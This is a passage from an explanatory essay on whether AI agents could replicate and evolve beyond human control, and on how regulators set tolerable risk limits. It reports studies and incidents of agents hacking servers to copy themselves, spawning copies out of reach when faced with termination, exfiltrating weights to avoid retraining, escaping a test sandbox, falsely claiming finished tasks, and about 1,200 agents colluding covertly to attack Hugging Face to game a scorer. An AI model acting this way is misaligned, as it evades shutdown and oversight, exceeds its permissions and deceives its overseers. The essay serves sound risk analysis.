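They also disagree about deception. Boudry thinks that when current models appear to deceive or blackmail people, they are mostly continuing a story as their training text suggests. Companies respond by retraining the models, so the behaviour puts a model at a disadvantage. He and Friederich also object that an AI that hides its selfishness to survive the breeder's selection must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from.

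That objection works against deliberate deception, but not against Ofria's digital organisms, which had no motives and still evolved to stop replicating in his test environment. Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception without intent, but says that deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations. Deceptive organisms did outcompete honest ones in Ofria's experiment, even while he was trying to remove them. However, his organisms were already competing to copy themselves, and commercial language models are not.

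The argument continued in letters to PNAS. In *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but found the "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated. Müller and colleagues, who quote this phrase in their July 2026 reply, stood by the claim that human-controlled breeding can go wrong and gave a reason that doesn't depend on examples from cows or dogs. Breeders of very complex systems can evaluate them only "phenotypically", by observing what they do, and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between usefulness and controllability increases this risk.

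Müller and colleagues also argue that the effects of deception matter more than whether it evolved or was trained. Deception gives a system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain further abilities. If these included copying itself with heritable changes, a breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem scenario. This argument is stronger than the one about intelligence in general, because it requires only one harmful ability and a route from it to escape. How likely that route is remains an open empirical question.

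### How far the comparison with livestock holds

A company that runs a model only on its own servers has more control over its reproduction than any farmer has over that of livestock, since every copy needs the company's computers. Once the company publishes the model's parameters, it has less control than a farmer whose cattle have escaped. An escaped cow needs a bull, a pasture and most of a year to produce one calf, while anyone with enough storage can copy the model as fast as they can download it.

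*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet many have established themselves there. AI agents depend on electricity and on servers that somebody pays for. This makes escape harder, but feral organisms show that such a handicap does not always prevent it.

The selection criteria are also less reassuring than the comparison with dogs suggests. When researchers selected AFlow's workflows for programming scores alone, the system came to refuse far fewer harmful requests. This was breeding in the full sense, since people set the criterion, and it weakened a safety trait that the criterion left out, though it did not produce a drive to escape. Commercial developers also select for obedience, and Boudry cites the observation that models have scored better on alignment tests over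 time. Those scores are good evidence about the behaviour the tests measure but weaker evidence about other behaviour.

Fast evolution gives a breeder less chance to correct mistakes. A dog breeder can watch a puppy grow up before deciding whether to breed from it. Hendrycks imagines future AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Selfish drives may need thousands of generations of blind selection, as Boudry says, but at a hundred generations an hour, five thousand would take about two days. Present experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine are much slower, and people can stop them at any time.

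How well breeders can see matters as much as how fast they must look. Suppose that breaking a rule brings an agent a fraction *a* more copies as long as nobody notices, and that breeders catch a fraction *q* of the rule-breakers in each generation and delete them before they reproduce. Rule-breaking then spreads if

(1 − q)(1 + a) > 1

If breaking a rule gives a machine 25 per cent more copies, breeders have to catch more than 20 per cent of the rule-breakers in every generation to make them rarer. Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, which favours Boudry's side. But competition raises the reward for breaking rules, and breeders then have to catch a larger share.

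Rare failures are harder to catch. An agent that breaks the rule in one job out of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a test of 1,000 jobs without a violation. By the same formula, the habit would spread only if it brought more than about 10 per cent extra copies, which is a lot to gain from something so rare. A catastrophic failure may bring no advantage, so selection wouldn't spread it, but breeders who never saw it wouldn't remove it either. Müller and colleagues are therefore right to worry about such a failure, even though it need not be selfish.

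Boudry and Friederich argue that opacity is nothing new and does not make selection blind, because breeders have always worked with organisms they did not understand. Potato varieties, for example, sometimes turned poisonous because breeding had reactivated a dormant gene. Their point is true, but the example also shows that breeders who select for traits they can see may miss harmful ones they can't. Unlike a potato, a machine could also behave differently while someone is testing it.

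### Tying human and machine reproduction together

People might instead try to ensure that machines do well only when humans do. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey describes how this could happen, using the origin of complex cells as a model. One free-living microbe ended up inside another, and its descendants became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Because mitochondria and their host cells now reproduce together, neither can leave more descendants by ruining the other.

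Such a partnership can begin without any tendency to cooperate, because outside conditions can impose it. Rainey illustrates this with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in the colour of a fluorescent protein, red or green. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell grew mixtures of them in 60 separate wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 mixtures closest to an even balance, which looked yellow, and used each to start two new wells. After 35 rounds the mixtures were still yellow, because selection between whole communities had held back the green strain. When the experimenters chose the survivors at random instead, the green strain grew faster and took over everywhere.

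For humans and AI, Rainey proposes that the outside condition could be a custom or law under which everyone carries an AI device and parents pass its contents to their children's devices. Software that helped its owners raise more children would leave more copies, so selection would act on the person and the device as a pair. The device would depend on its owner from the start, and the owner would come to depend on it over time. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that growing interdependence could eventually make humans and AI function as a single individual.

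This would give people some protection, because software that destroyed the families it belonged to would disappear with them. But it would protect their reproduction, not their welfare. An assistant that made its owner miserable but persuaded her to have six children would spread. The protection would also depend on families with harmful software leaving fewer descendants, just as the yellow mixtures survived because the experimenters discarded half the wells every two days. It would be slow too, because selection between families acts over human generations, while the software could change many thousands of times within one.

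The arrangement also depends on software passing mainly from parent to child. Rainey says gut microbes and their human hosts would evolve as a unit if babies got the microbes only from their mothers and acquired none later. But phones get new software from companies all the time, and a program that arrives in updates can keep spreading even if it harms particular families, as long as the company keeps distributing it. Rainey worries that states, or political and religious groups, would interfere with what parents pass on in order to steer behaviour towards their own goals.

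People would probably become dependent well before the protection arrived. *Pan-Evo*, an article on the evolution of information, suggests that people who leave mental tasks to AI might gradually lose the brain functions those tasks require, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous. It adds that this could take thousands of generations. But a few years of relying on a system for work, money or medical care is enough to create practical dependence. Rainey expects continued selection to bind the partners so closely that they would stay together without any law requiring it. By then, parents who distrusted the software could no longer realistically raise a child without it.

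## How close AI systems are to reproducing and evolving on their own

Breeders and lawmakers can shape machines only while people control how the machines reproduce. To keep a population going without human help, AI systems would need money to rent computers or a way to use other people's without permission. They would also have to make copies that can copy themselves, and avoid removal long enough to do so. For the population to evolve, the copies would also have to inherit differences that affect how many copies they leave.

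Renting a server to run an AI agent is cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a server that can run a capable small model at one to two dollars an hour. An agent that paid for its own server would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and twice that to support one copy as well.

### Tests of the separate skills

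The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, separately tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Its *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations published in 2025, covers obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. On 15 of the 20, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, since a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of single attempts meets it. The best model met it on the hardest versions of the tasks in nine of the 20 evaluations.

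The models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency, and they talked some simulated people into giving them money. All of them failed a simple identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others noticed the environment was simulated and refused to continue, so a low score doesn't always mean a lack of ability.

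Scores have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They remained weakest at starting copies and keeping access to machines, and AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. To replicate in the real world, an agent must complete every stage in turn. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate or that it would try to.

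### Tests of the whole process

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested self-replication from start to finish. The researchers gave each of 32 open-weight models a scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands on a computer, and told it to start a new running copy of itself. A trial succeeded if the copy ran separately and answered a greeting. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

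The agents had to work out the procedure themselves, and the researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. But the researchers supplied login details and a service that assigned the copy a destination. That destination was a separate container (a walled-off section of a computer) on the same physical server, so no agent had to find a machine, pay for it or break into it.

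Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research added a break-in to the task. They told agents to gain access to a server with a known weakness, install a model and its scaffold there, and start the copy. Qwen models, whose parameters are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own parameters, so they copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
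|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
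| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT results measure skill at installing a model on a hacked machine, not self-replication, because the installed copies had none of the abilities that made Opus 4.6 so successful. The Qwen models did replicate themselves, and the smallest did best. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its success rate falls to 15 per cent if those refusals count as failures. With open-weight models, anyone can remove such refusals by retraining.

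Some of the copies went on to copy themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, which copied itself to one in Finland, which copied itself to one in India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the chain, though the last copy was still able to continue. This was one successful chain. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate without refusals was 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. The targets differed from step to step, so these figures don't show whether the copies were getting worse.

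### From a successful copy to a growing population

A lineage grows only if its reproduction number, R, is above one. Suppose each copy attacks *n* suitable machines before someone removes it, and succeeds against a fraction *p* of them. Then

R = n × p

At the 33 per cent success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, a copy would have to attack at least four machines for R to exceed one. At a 6 per cent success rate, it would have to attack 17. Air and colleagues report that each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that attacked one machine an hour could make 240 attempts in ten days. Companies would probably notice sooner if a server suddenly received a large file (119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B) and started running a language model, but even one day would allow 24 attempts, which is enough at either success rate.

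A shortage of suitable machines limits these agents much more than time does. Air and colleagues told the agent which machines to attack, and built each one with a single simple flaw, no defensive layers and login details stored where the agent could reach them. Every target also had graphics processors with enough memory to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Against ordinary servers *p* could be close to zero, and the agents would also have to find suitable ones. Air and colleagues did not test this search, which they call the likely main bottleneck. Palisade has published a simulator that, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, extrapolates what would happen if agents spread just as effectively in the real world. The simulation therefore assumes that agents can find suitable servers, which is the step with the least evidence.

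These obstacles could shrink as models get smaller and more companies install suitable processors. Publishing a model's parameters removes another obstacle. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the Qwen model from a public website instead of copying it from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this.

### Survival and motive

Researchers know less about whether agents could survive attempts to remove them. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested agents that manage their own service on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed most models in a green zone for self-replication and some reasoning models in a yellow zone, where stronger safeguards are needed. None reached the red zone, where development or deployment should stop.

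A later edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a threat of termination. An automated process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service, which the agent had been told to keep available. Of 21 model variants, 18 started at least one extra copy in some runs. Most of them just added copies to the group that the process was shrinking. Seven set up a separate group out of the process's reach, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70 per cent of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash often started far more copies than it needed but put them out of reach in only 20 per cent of runs.

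The agents already had permission to start programs on the cluster, and the routine working against them followed a fixed pattern. A person looking for unauthorised copies could have deleted the second group as easily as the first. The developer of a closed model such as Claude could also have switched off the original and all its copies at once, so Pan and colleagues left such models out of their tests.

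The test shows that an agent may copy itself without being told to, if copying serves its task. Pan and colleagues also observed agents that moved themselves elsewhere without explicit instructions after learning that people intended to shut them down. Müller and colleagues cite Pan's study for their claim that AI systems have replicated "without explicit prompting". That claim fits these additional scenarios, but not the main result of 11 systems out of 32, because every system in that test was explicitly told to replicate.

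Spontaneous attempts appear to be rare. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen none in its evaluations. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own parameters in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent without that training. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on a situation the researchers had created.

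But a person could start a population by instructing the first agent to spread, and each copy could pass the instruction on, as happened in the chain from Canada to India. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about AI acting on its own. The two dangers are connected, because a criminal who releases self-replicating agents may be unable to recall them.

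Developers now give replication less weight in their safety rules than they used to. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then in 2024 as a "checkpoint", and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released. The system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview describes a related incident in which the model found and used real software flaws to get out of a closed test environment. According to Air and colleagues, the model did not transfer its parameters or replicate.

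### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together for days without permission. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each to work alone. Some exercises were accidentally impossible to solve. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the exercises' automated scorer worked.

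The agents shared findings, built common tools and assigned one another work, with one agent sending out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of a good score but would give the group information. Others recruited for these experiments, looking for agents with little budget left. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run.

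The group grew by recruitment, as many of the additional agents OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July found the message board. Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent soon joined in. One became the "successor" of the agent that had started the board and received a file of its findings, but OpenAI had launched both and given them the same exercise. A group like this can grow only if a company keeps starting agents, and activity dropped sharply after many runs ended on 12 July.

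However, knowledge outlasted the agents that found it. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after their runs had finished. When one agent confirmed another's discovery about Hugging Face's systems and posted the result, hundreds of agents left other projects to use it. Methods varied, persisted and spread unequally, which comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions for selection. The methods could evolve within days even though the agents left no descendants.

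The investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the large amount of material, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, and their data lacked a small part of the activity. Their main findings don't include any copying of the models themselves, but given these gaps, this doesn't prove that none took place. The incident is strong evidence that agents can organise on a large scale without having been selected for cooperation.

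### Why computer worms have not evolved much

Computer worms have met most of the requirements for a self-sustaining population for decades. The Morris worm spread through the early internet in 1988, running on other people's machines without permission. Later worms have done the same and survived many attempts to remove them. However, worms have shown little open-ended adaptation. Some malicious programs disguise their code differently in each copy to avoid detection, but the code still does the same thing, and new abilities nearly always come from programmers.

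Ordinary software evolves poorly, partly because it is fragile. A worm with a randomly changed instruction will probably crash or behave as before, so copying errors rarely produce useful variation. Ray's system and Avida both needed special machine languages in which programs could mutate and still run. An AI agent's instructions are in plain language, and the agent can still follow them after most changes to a sentence. Agents can also change themselves deliberately, so a population of them would have much more useful variation than any population of worms.

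A worm can be smaller than a single photograph and run on almost any computer that has the right flaw, while a language model needs gigabytes of storage and costly processors. A third kind of replicator, a prompt, might avoid these requirements. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 experiment in which a prompt spread from one application to another by getting each application's language model to pass it on. The prompt needs no model of its own because it uses each application's model, much as a virus uses the machinery of the cell it infects. It could vary if a model reworded it, though the experiment did not show that versions competed.

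### Whether any system has everything at once

Replication tests have examined inherited differences less than any of the other requirements for evolution. In Palisade's chain, each copy had the same parameters and instruction as its parent. The copies differed in details such as folder names and start-up files, but nobody measured whether these differences affected the number of further copies. Each machine in the chain also produced only one successor, so no variants competed.

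Other experiments show that agents can pass on what they acquire. Liu and colleagues let agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw use Moltbook for 48 hours. Some rewrote the file that holds their core instructions, though agents whose file began with strict safety rules mostly did not change it. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to agents running on other language models and tried 30 attacks on them. With the new file, the share of successful attacks fell from 53 to 33 per cent for one model and from 23 to 13 per cent for another. The sample is small, and the inherited change made agents safer, unlike the changes in Shao's experiments. But a change that one agent made to itself altered the behaviour of others, as heredity requires.

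| Case | Copying | Inherited differences | Effect on number of copies | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra and Avida | By the programs | Yes | Yes | Simulated computers that researchers ran |
| Computer worms | By the programs | Few | Little lasting adaptation | Other people's machines |
| Pan's agents | By the agents | Not tested | Not tested | Supplied by researchers |
| Palisade's chain | By the agents | Same model and instruction | No competition | Servers that researchers prepared for hacking |
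| OpenClaw agents | Researchers copied one file | Yes | Not tested | Supplied by researchers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents wrote modified versions of themselves | Yes | Yes, by the researchers' rule | Supplied by researchers |
| Hugging Face incident | None among the main findings | Shared methods | Not shown | Supplied mainly by OpenAI |

None of these cases involves language-model agents that both copy themselves onto machines nobody prepared for them and pass on differences that determine which lineages grow. Müller and colleagues, who consider the threat urgent, agree that the replication seen so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry is therefore right that no self-sustaining, evolving population of AI agents has appeared yet.

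It is harder to judge how close AI agents are to forming an evolving lineage, because some of the missing steps are small. If the agents in Palisade's chain could edit their instruction before passing it on, edits that helped copies break into more machines would spread. Such a lineage would still need enough machines to keep R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, above one for many generations. That depends on how many vulnerable servers can run these models and how quickly their owners notice intruders, and the replication tests measured neither.

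## How acceptable levels of risk are set

People can decide what probability of a self-sustaining lineage of AI agents they would tolerate, even though nobody has measured the actual probability. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have made similar decisions for decades, using several methods that can produce very different limits for the same hazard.

### How people choose a limit

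Regulators can judge a new risk against dangers that people already live with. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report that some regulators have looked at the risks people accept when they drive, and that the US nuclear regulator compared reactors with coal-fired power stations. But drivers choose their risk and get something in return, so the comparison with driving fits less well for the neighbours of someone who breeds robots, even if his machines endanger them less than traffic does. According to *Valuation of health and safety benefits*, people also typically fear an early death from some causes considerably more than from others, which death rates don't reflect.

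Most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Many now use the same limit for an individual, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. Their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because regulators who copy one another do not reach it independently.

Another approach weighs harm against benefit in money. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Britain. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) values the prevention of one death at about £1 million, a figure that came from the appraisal of new roads. Officials can use this figure, which isn't the price of any real person's life, to compare a measure that costs £3 million and should prevent two deaths with one that costs £500,000 and should prevent one.

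This method alone sets no upper limit on risk. If robots produced £1 billion of benefits a year, the benefits would outweigh up to 1,000 deaths a year at this price, even if everyone who died was a neighbour of the company who had never bought anything from it. HSE doesn't rely on the method alone, because it believes society regards some risks as too likely or too extreme to accept. Benefits can also be as hard to measure as harms. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators borrowed aviation's acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. An AI company's revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery, and would include what customers pay for an agent that cheats their competitors.

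Experts can set standards without estimating probabilities. For example, Pinner Fair brings about 50,000 people into the centre of a London suburb each year. In 1993, HSE staff watched the rides go up, run and come down, compared the fair with similar events, and ranked the dangers on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The showmen, the council and the emergency services agreed on changes, and a year later the fair was significantly safer. This worked because the inspectors knew what a well-run fair looks like, but nobody has comparable experience with populations of evolving machines. Experts who always insist on the best available technology can also ask for far too much. HSE gives the example of requiring a furniture workshop to be as clean as a medicine factory.

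Regulators can also ask the public which risks are acceptable. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain's Health and Safety Commission consulted on whether companies that run such activities should need a licence. Few people had died this way, and licensing was normally for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. The public still wanted licensing, and it became law in 1996. Consultation brings in values that death rates leave out, but a majority can use it to impose a danger on a minority. It also misses the people whom later generations of machines will affect.

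### Britain's limits and the ALARP rule

HSE combines these methods by dividing risks into three regions. It rules out activities in the "unacceptable" region, whatever their benefits, unless the risk can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to allow them. In the "broadly acceptable" region, the risk is so small that HSE does not usually ask for further reductions. In the "tolerable" region between them, people may go ahead for the sake of the benefits if they keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

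The boundaries are annual chances of death for one person. The upper boundary is 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has to bear the risk for the good of society. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. HSE treats these figures as guidelines and notes that the upper limits rarely constrain industries, since most have much lower risks. In construction, for example, about 1 in 21,000 workers died at work in 1999–2000. Gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s. Although that risk is in the broadly acceptable region, HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

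Most decisions therefore depend on the ALARP rule. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* bases the rule on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, under which an owner must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ALARP may require a precaution that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject because it costs more than it is worth.

Suppose a workshop that builds evolved robots has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten neighbours. This puts each neighbour's risk in the tolerable region. A steel shutter would halve the risk for 20 years, so the expected number of deaths it would prevent is

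10 × 1/20,000 × 1/2 × 20 = 0.005

At £1 million per death, this is worth £5,000, and an ordinary analysis would rule out any shutter that cost more. ALARP would require the owner to spend more, but how much more is a matter of judgement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which applied to major chemical sites until HSE withdrew it, mentions ten times the benefit as a suggested maximum. At that maximum, the owner might have to spend up to £50,000.

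This calculation assumes that the shutter works as well in year twenty as in year one. That would be false if the robots multiplied or became strong enough to bend steel as they evolved. HSE tells assessors to question whether the relationship between accidents and time will stay constant, and it expects people to review tolerable risks periodically. For machines that reproduce, it would make more sense to schedule these reviews by generations than by years.

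Koessler and colleagues note complaints that ALARP is vague and makes companies too cautious to innovate. The vagueness is useful because a rule that doesn't list precautions can apply to a hazard nobody foresaw. But companies usually show that they comply by following established good practice. For a new technology, HSE expects them to follow whatever good practice is relevant, then estimate the remaining risk and compare the cost of each further precaution with the risk it would remove.

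When HSE can't make its usual estimates because of uncertainty, it uses credible scenarios instead. These range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, and they get worse as the uncertainty grows. If a chemical might cause cancer, for example, officials may assume that it does and control it very strictly. Müller and colleagues have a less flexible rule, which is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. But the uncertainty about evolving machines is so great that both approaches could lead to the same scenario.

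The 2001 document is now in an archive, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was moving the framework to its website and did not intend to change the principles. The duty to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable" remains in Britain's main workplace safety law. HSE also requires companies to get its consent before they start certain potentially high-risk activities. Such a requirement would suit evolving machines, because a regulator may be unable to recall a population after its release.

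### Targets for reactors and aircraft

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets safety goals relative to other dangers. It aims to keep the average risk that a person near a nuclear plant will die promptly from a reactor accident below 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in all other accidents. If other accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the limit would be one in two million. A second goal limits cancer deaths from the plant's operation to 0.1 per cent of cancer deaths from all other causes. Both goals become stricter as these other risks fall.

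The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety goals come from a policy statement rather than a regulation, but they have influenced regulatory decisions. In 1990, the commissioners told their staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough". In a 1998 paper, NRC staff pointed out that annual averages may need a supplement, because a reactor can be substantially more dangerous for a short time during temporary arrangements. An annual average could similarly hide one unusually dangerous generation of machines. The staff also cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage from a reactor accident can have a major effect on society, which goals stated only in deaths leave out.

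Aviation measures risk per hour of flight. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration document under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Under such a limit, the number of accidents still depends on how many hours aircraft fly.

A limit must also specify which harms it covers. US regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. If a regulator took a limit meant for all the dangers of evolving robots and applied it separately to multiplication, maladaptation and domination, the permitted risk would triple.

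Geography and time raise similar problems. Koessler and colleagues cite the 1983 version of the NRC's goals, which set one limit for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles. They suggest a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, because companies provide their services everywhere. They consider twelve months a convenient period but warn that slower harms, such as the development of a biological weapon, could fall outside it. A lineage that spread quietly for two years before doing any damage would also fall outside it.

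### How often large accidents may happen

A single accident that kills 1,000 people and 1,000 accidents that kill one person each can pose the same risk to each individual, so regulators don't only limit individual risk. They also use FN curves, which show how often accidents that kill at least N people may happen. The curve slopes downwards because larger accidents have to be rarer. Assessors draw a second curve for the plant they are assessing, and the plant is too dangerous if any part of its curve rises above the permitted one.

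HSE has set one point on such a curve. It regards the risk as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is estimated to happen at a single major industrial site more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

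To extend the limit to other accidents, HSE's withdrawn guidance assumes a straight line with a slope of −1 on a graph with logarithmic scales. Since 50 deaths divided by 5,000 years is 0.01 deaths a year, the line is

F(N) = 0.01 / N

where F(N) is the highest permitted yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. An accident that kills ten times as many people may happen only one-tenth as often. A steeper line would express a special aversion to large accidents. With a slope of −2, an accident ten times as deadly would have to be a hundred times rarer. HSE noted that research had questioned whether to build such an aversion into the mathematics.

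The table extends HSE's point along both lines until it reaches the whole human population. These figures are arithmetic, not a regulator's rule.

| Deaths in one event | Highest yearly frequency, slope −1 | Highest yearly frequency, slope −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
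| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 billion billion |

By this arithmetic, a system that could kill everyone would be tolerable only if people expected it to do so less than once in 800 billion years, almost 60 times the age of the universe. Extending HSE's limit this far is doubtful, however, because going from 50 deaths to 8 billion multiplies the death toll by 160 million, and HSE meant the limit for major industrial installations. It warns that the limit may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

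Regulators disagree even about much smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British officials considered a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss officials set the limit at 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Because official limits for 1,000 deaths can differ by a factor of 100,000, extrapolating from one British limit provides poor evidence of what risk people would accept of 8 billion deaths.

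A slope of −1 may also be too lenient, because it treats the death of everyone as only 8 billion separate deaths, ignoring that there would be no survivors to rebuild and no later generations. HSE gives extra weight to hazards that could affect future generations, but it has no agreed figure for how much. Moving from a slope of −1 to −2 makes the limit for 8 billion deaths 160 million times stricter.

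One can also argue for a looser limit. HSE points out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. If evolving machines prevented other disasters, refusing them would also lead to deaths. Anyone making this argument would need evidence that the machines do prevent disasters and that machines that do not reproduce could not provide the same benefit.

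Limits on individual risk are also a poor guide to such a disaster. Suppose a population of machines had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's risk would just meet HSE's limit for members of the public, but the expected number of deaths would be 800,000 a year. The extended curve would allow a chance of only 1 in 800 billion a year, which is 80 million times stricter. Even people who reject that figure therefore have good reason not to apply an individual limit to a danger that everyone shares.

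### Thresholds for AI

A threshold for AI can be based on computing power, capabilities or risk. A compute threshold is a number of calculations used to train a model. The EU AI Act applies stricter requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold is something the model can do, such as giving useful help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. For the coding agents, a capability threshold might be the ability to copy themselves onto servers that nobody prepared for them, and a risk threshold might be a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that they cause a major blackout.

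Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to the danger of evolving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on software tasks while using the same language model throughout. An agent that improves by rewriting its tools and instructions may never cross a threshold based on computing power, however capable it becomes.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk they will accept, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. To connect the two, they need a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm. Suppose the limit is the 1 in 100,000 chance of a blackout. Assessors might guess that there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that someone tells an agent to spread, a 1 in 10 chance that a growing lineage survives attempts to remove it, and a 1 in 10 chance that a surviving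 lineage causes a blackout. Let q be the chance that an agent with instructions to spread starts a growing lineage, one with R above one. The limit then requires

0.1 × q × 0.1 × 0.1 ≤ 0.00001

so q may be at most 1 per cent. Developers would have to add safeguards or stop before agents reached that level. The answer depends heavily on the three guesses. If all three steps were in fact certain, the highest acceptable q would be 0.001 per cent, a thousand times lower.

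Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not yet determine them, because AI has caused few serious incidents that assessors could learn from, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to produce a low estimate. They suggest that different people estimate different steps leading to harm, so that nobody can easily adjust the final figure. For a biological weapon, one assessor might consider how the attacker gets the idea, and others how the attacker acquires, multiplies, prepares and releases the agent.

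Risk thresholds still have two advantages over capability thresholds. A company that sets one in advance finds it harder to decide later that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. It can also compare different dangers on a common scale. Without that scale, it might unknowingly tolerate a thousand times more risk from self-replication than from cyberattacks.

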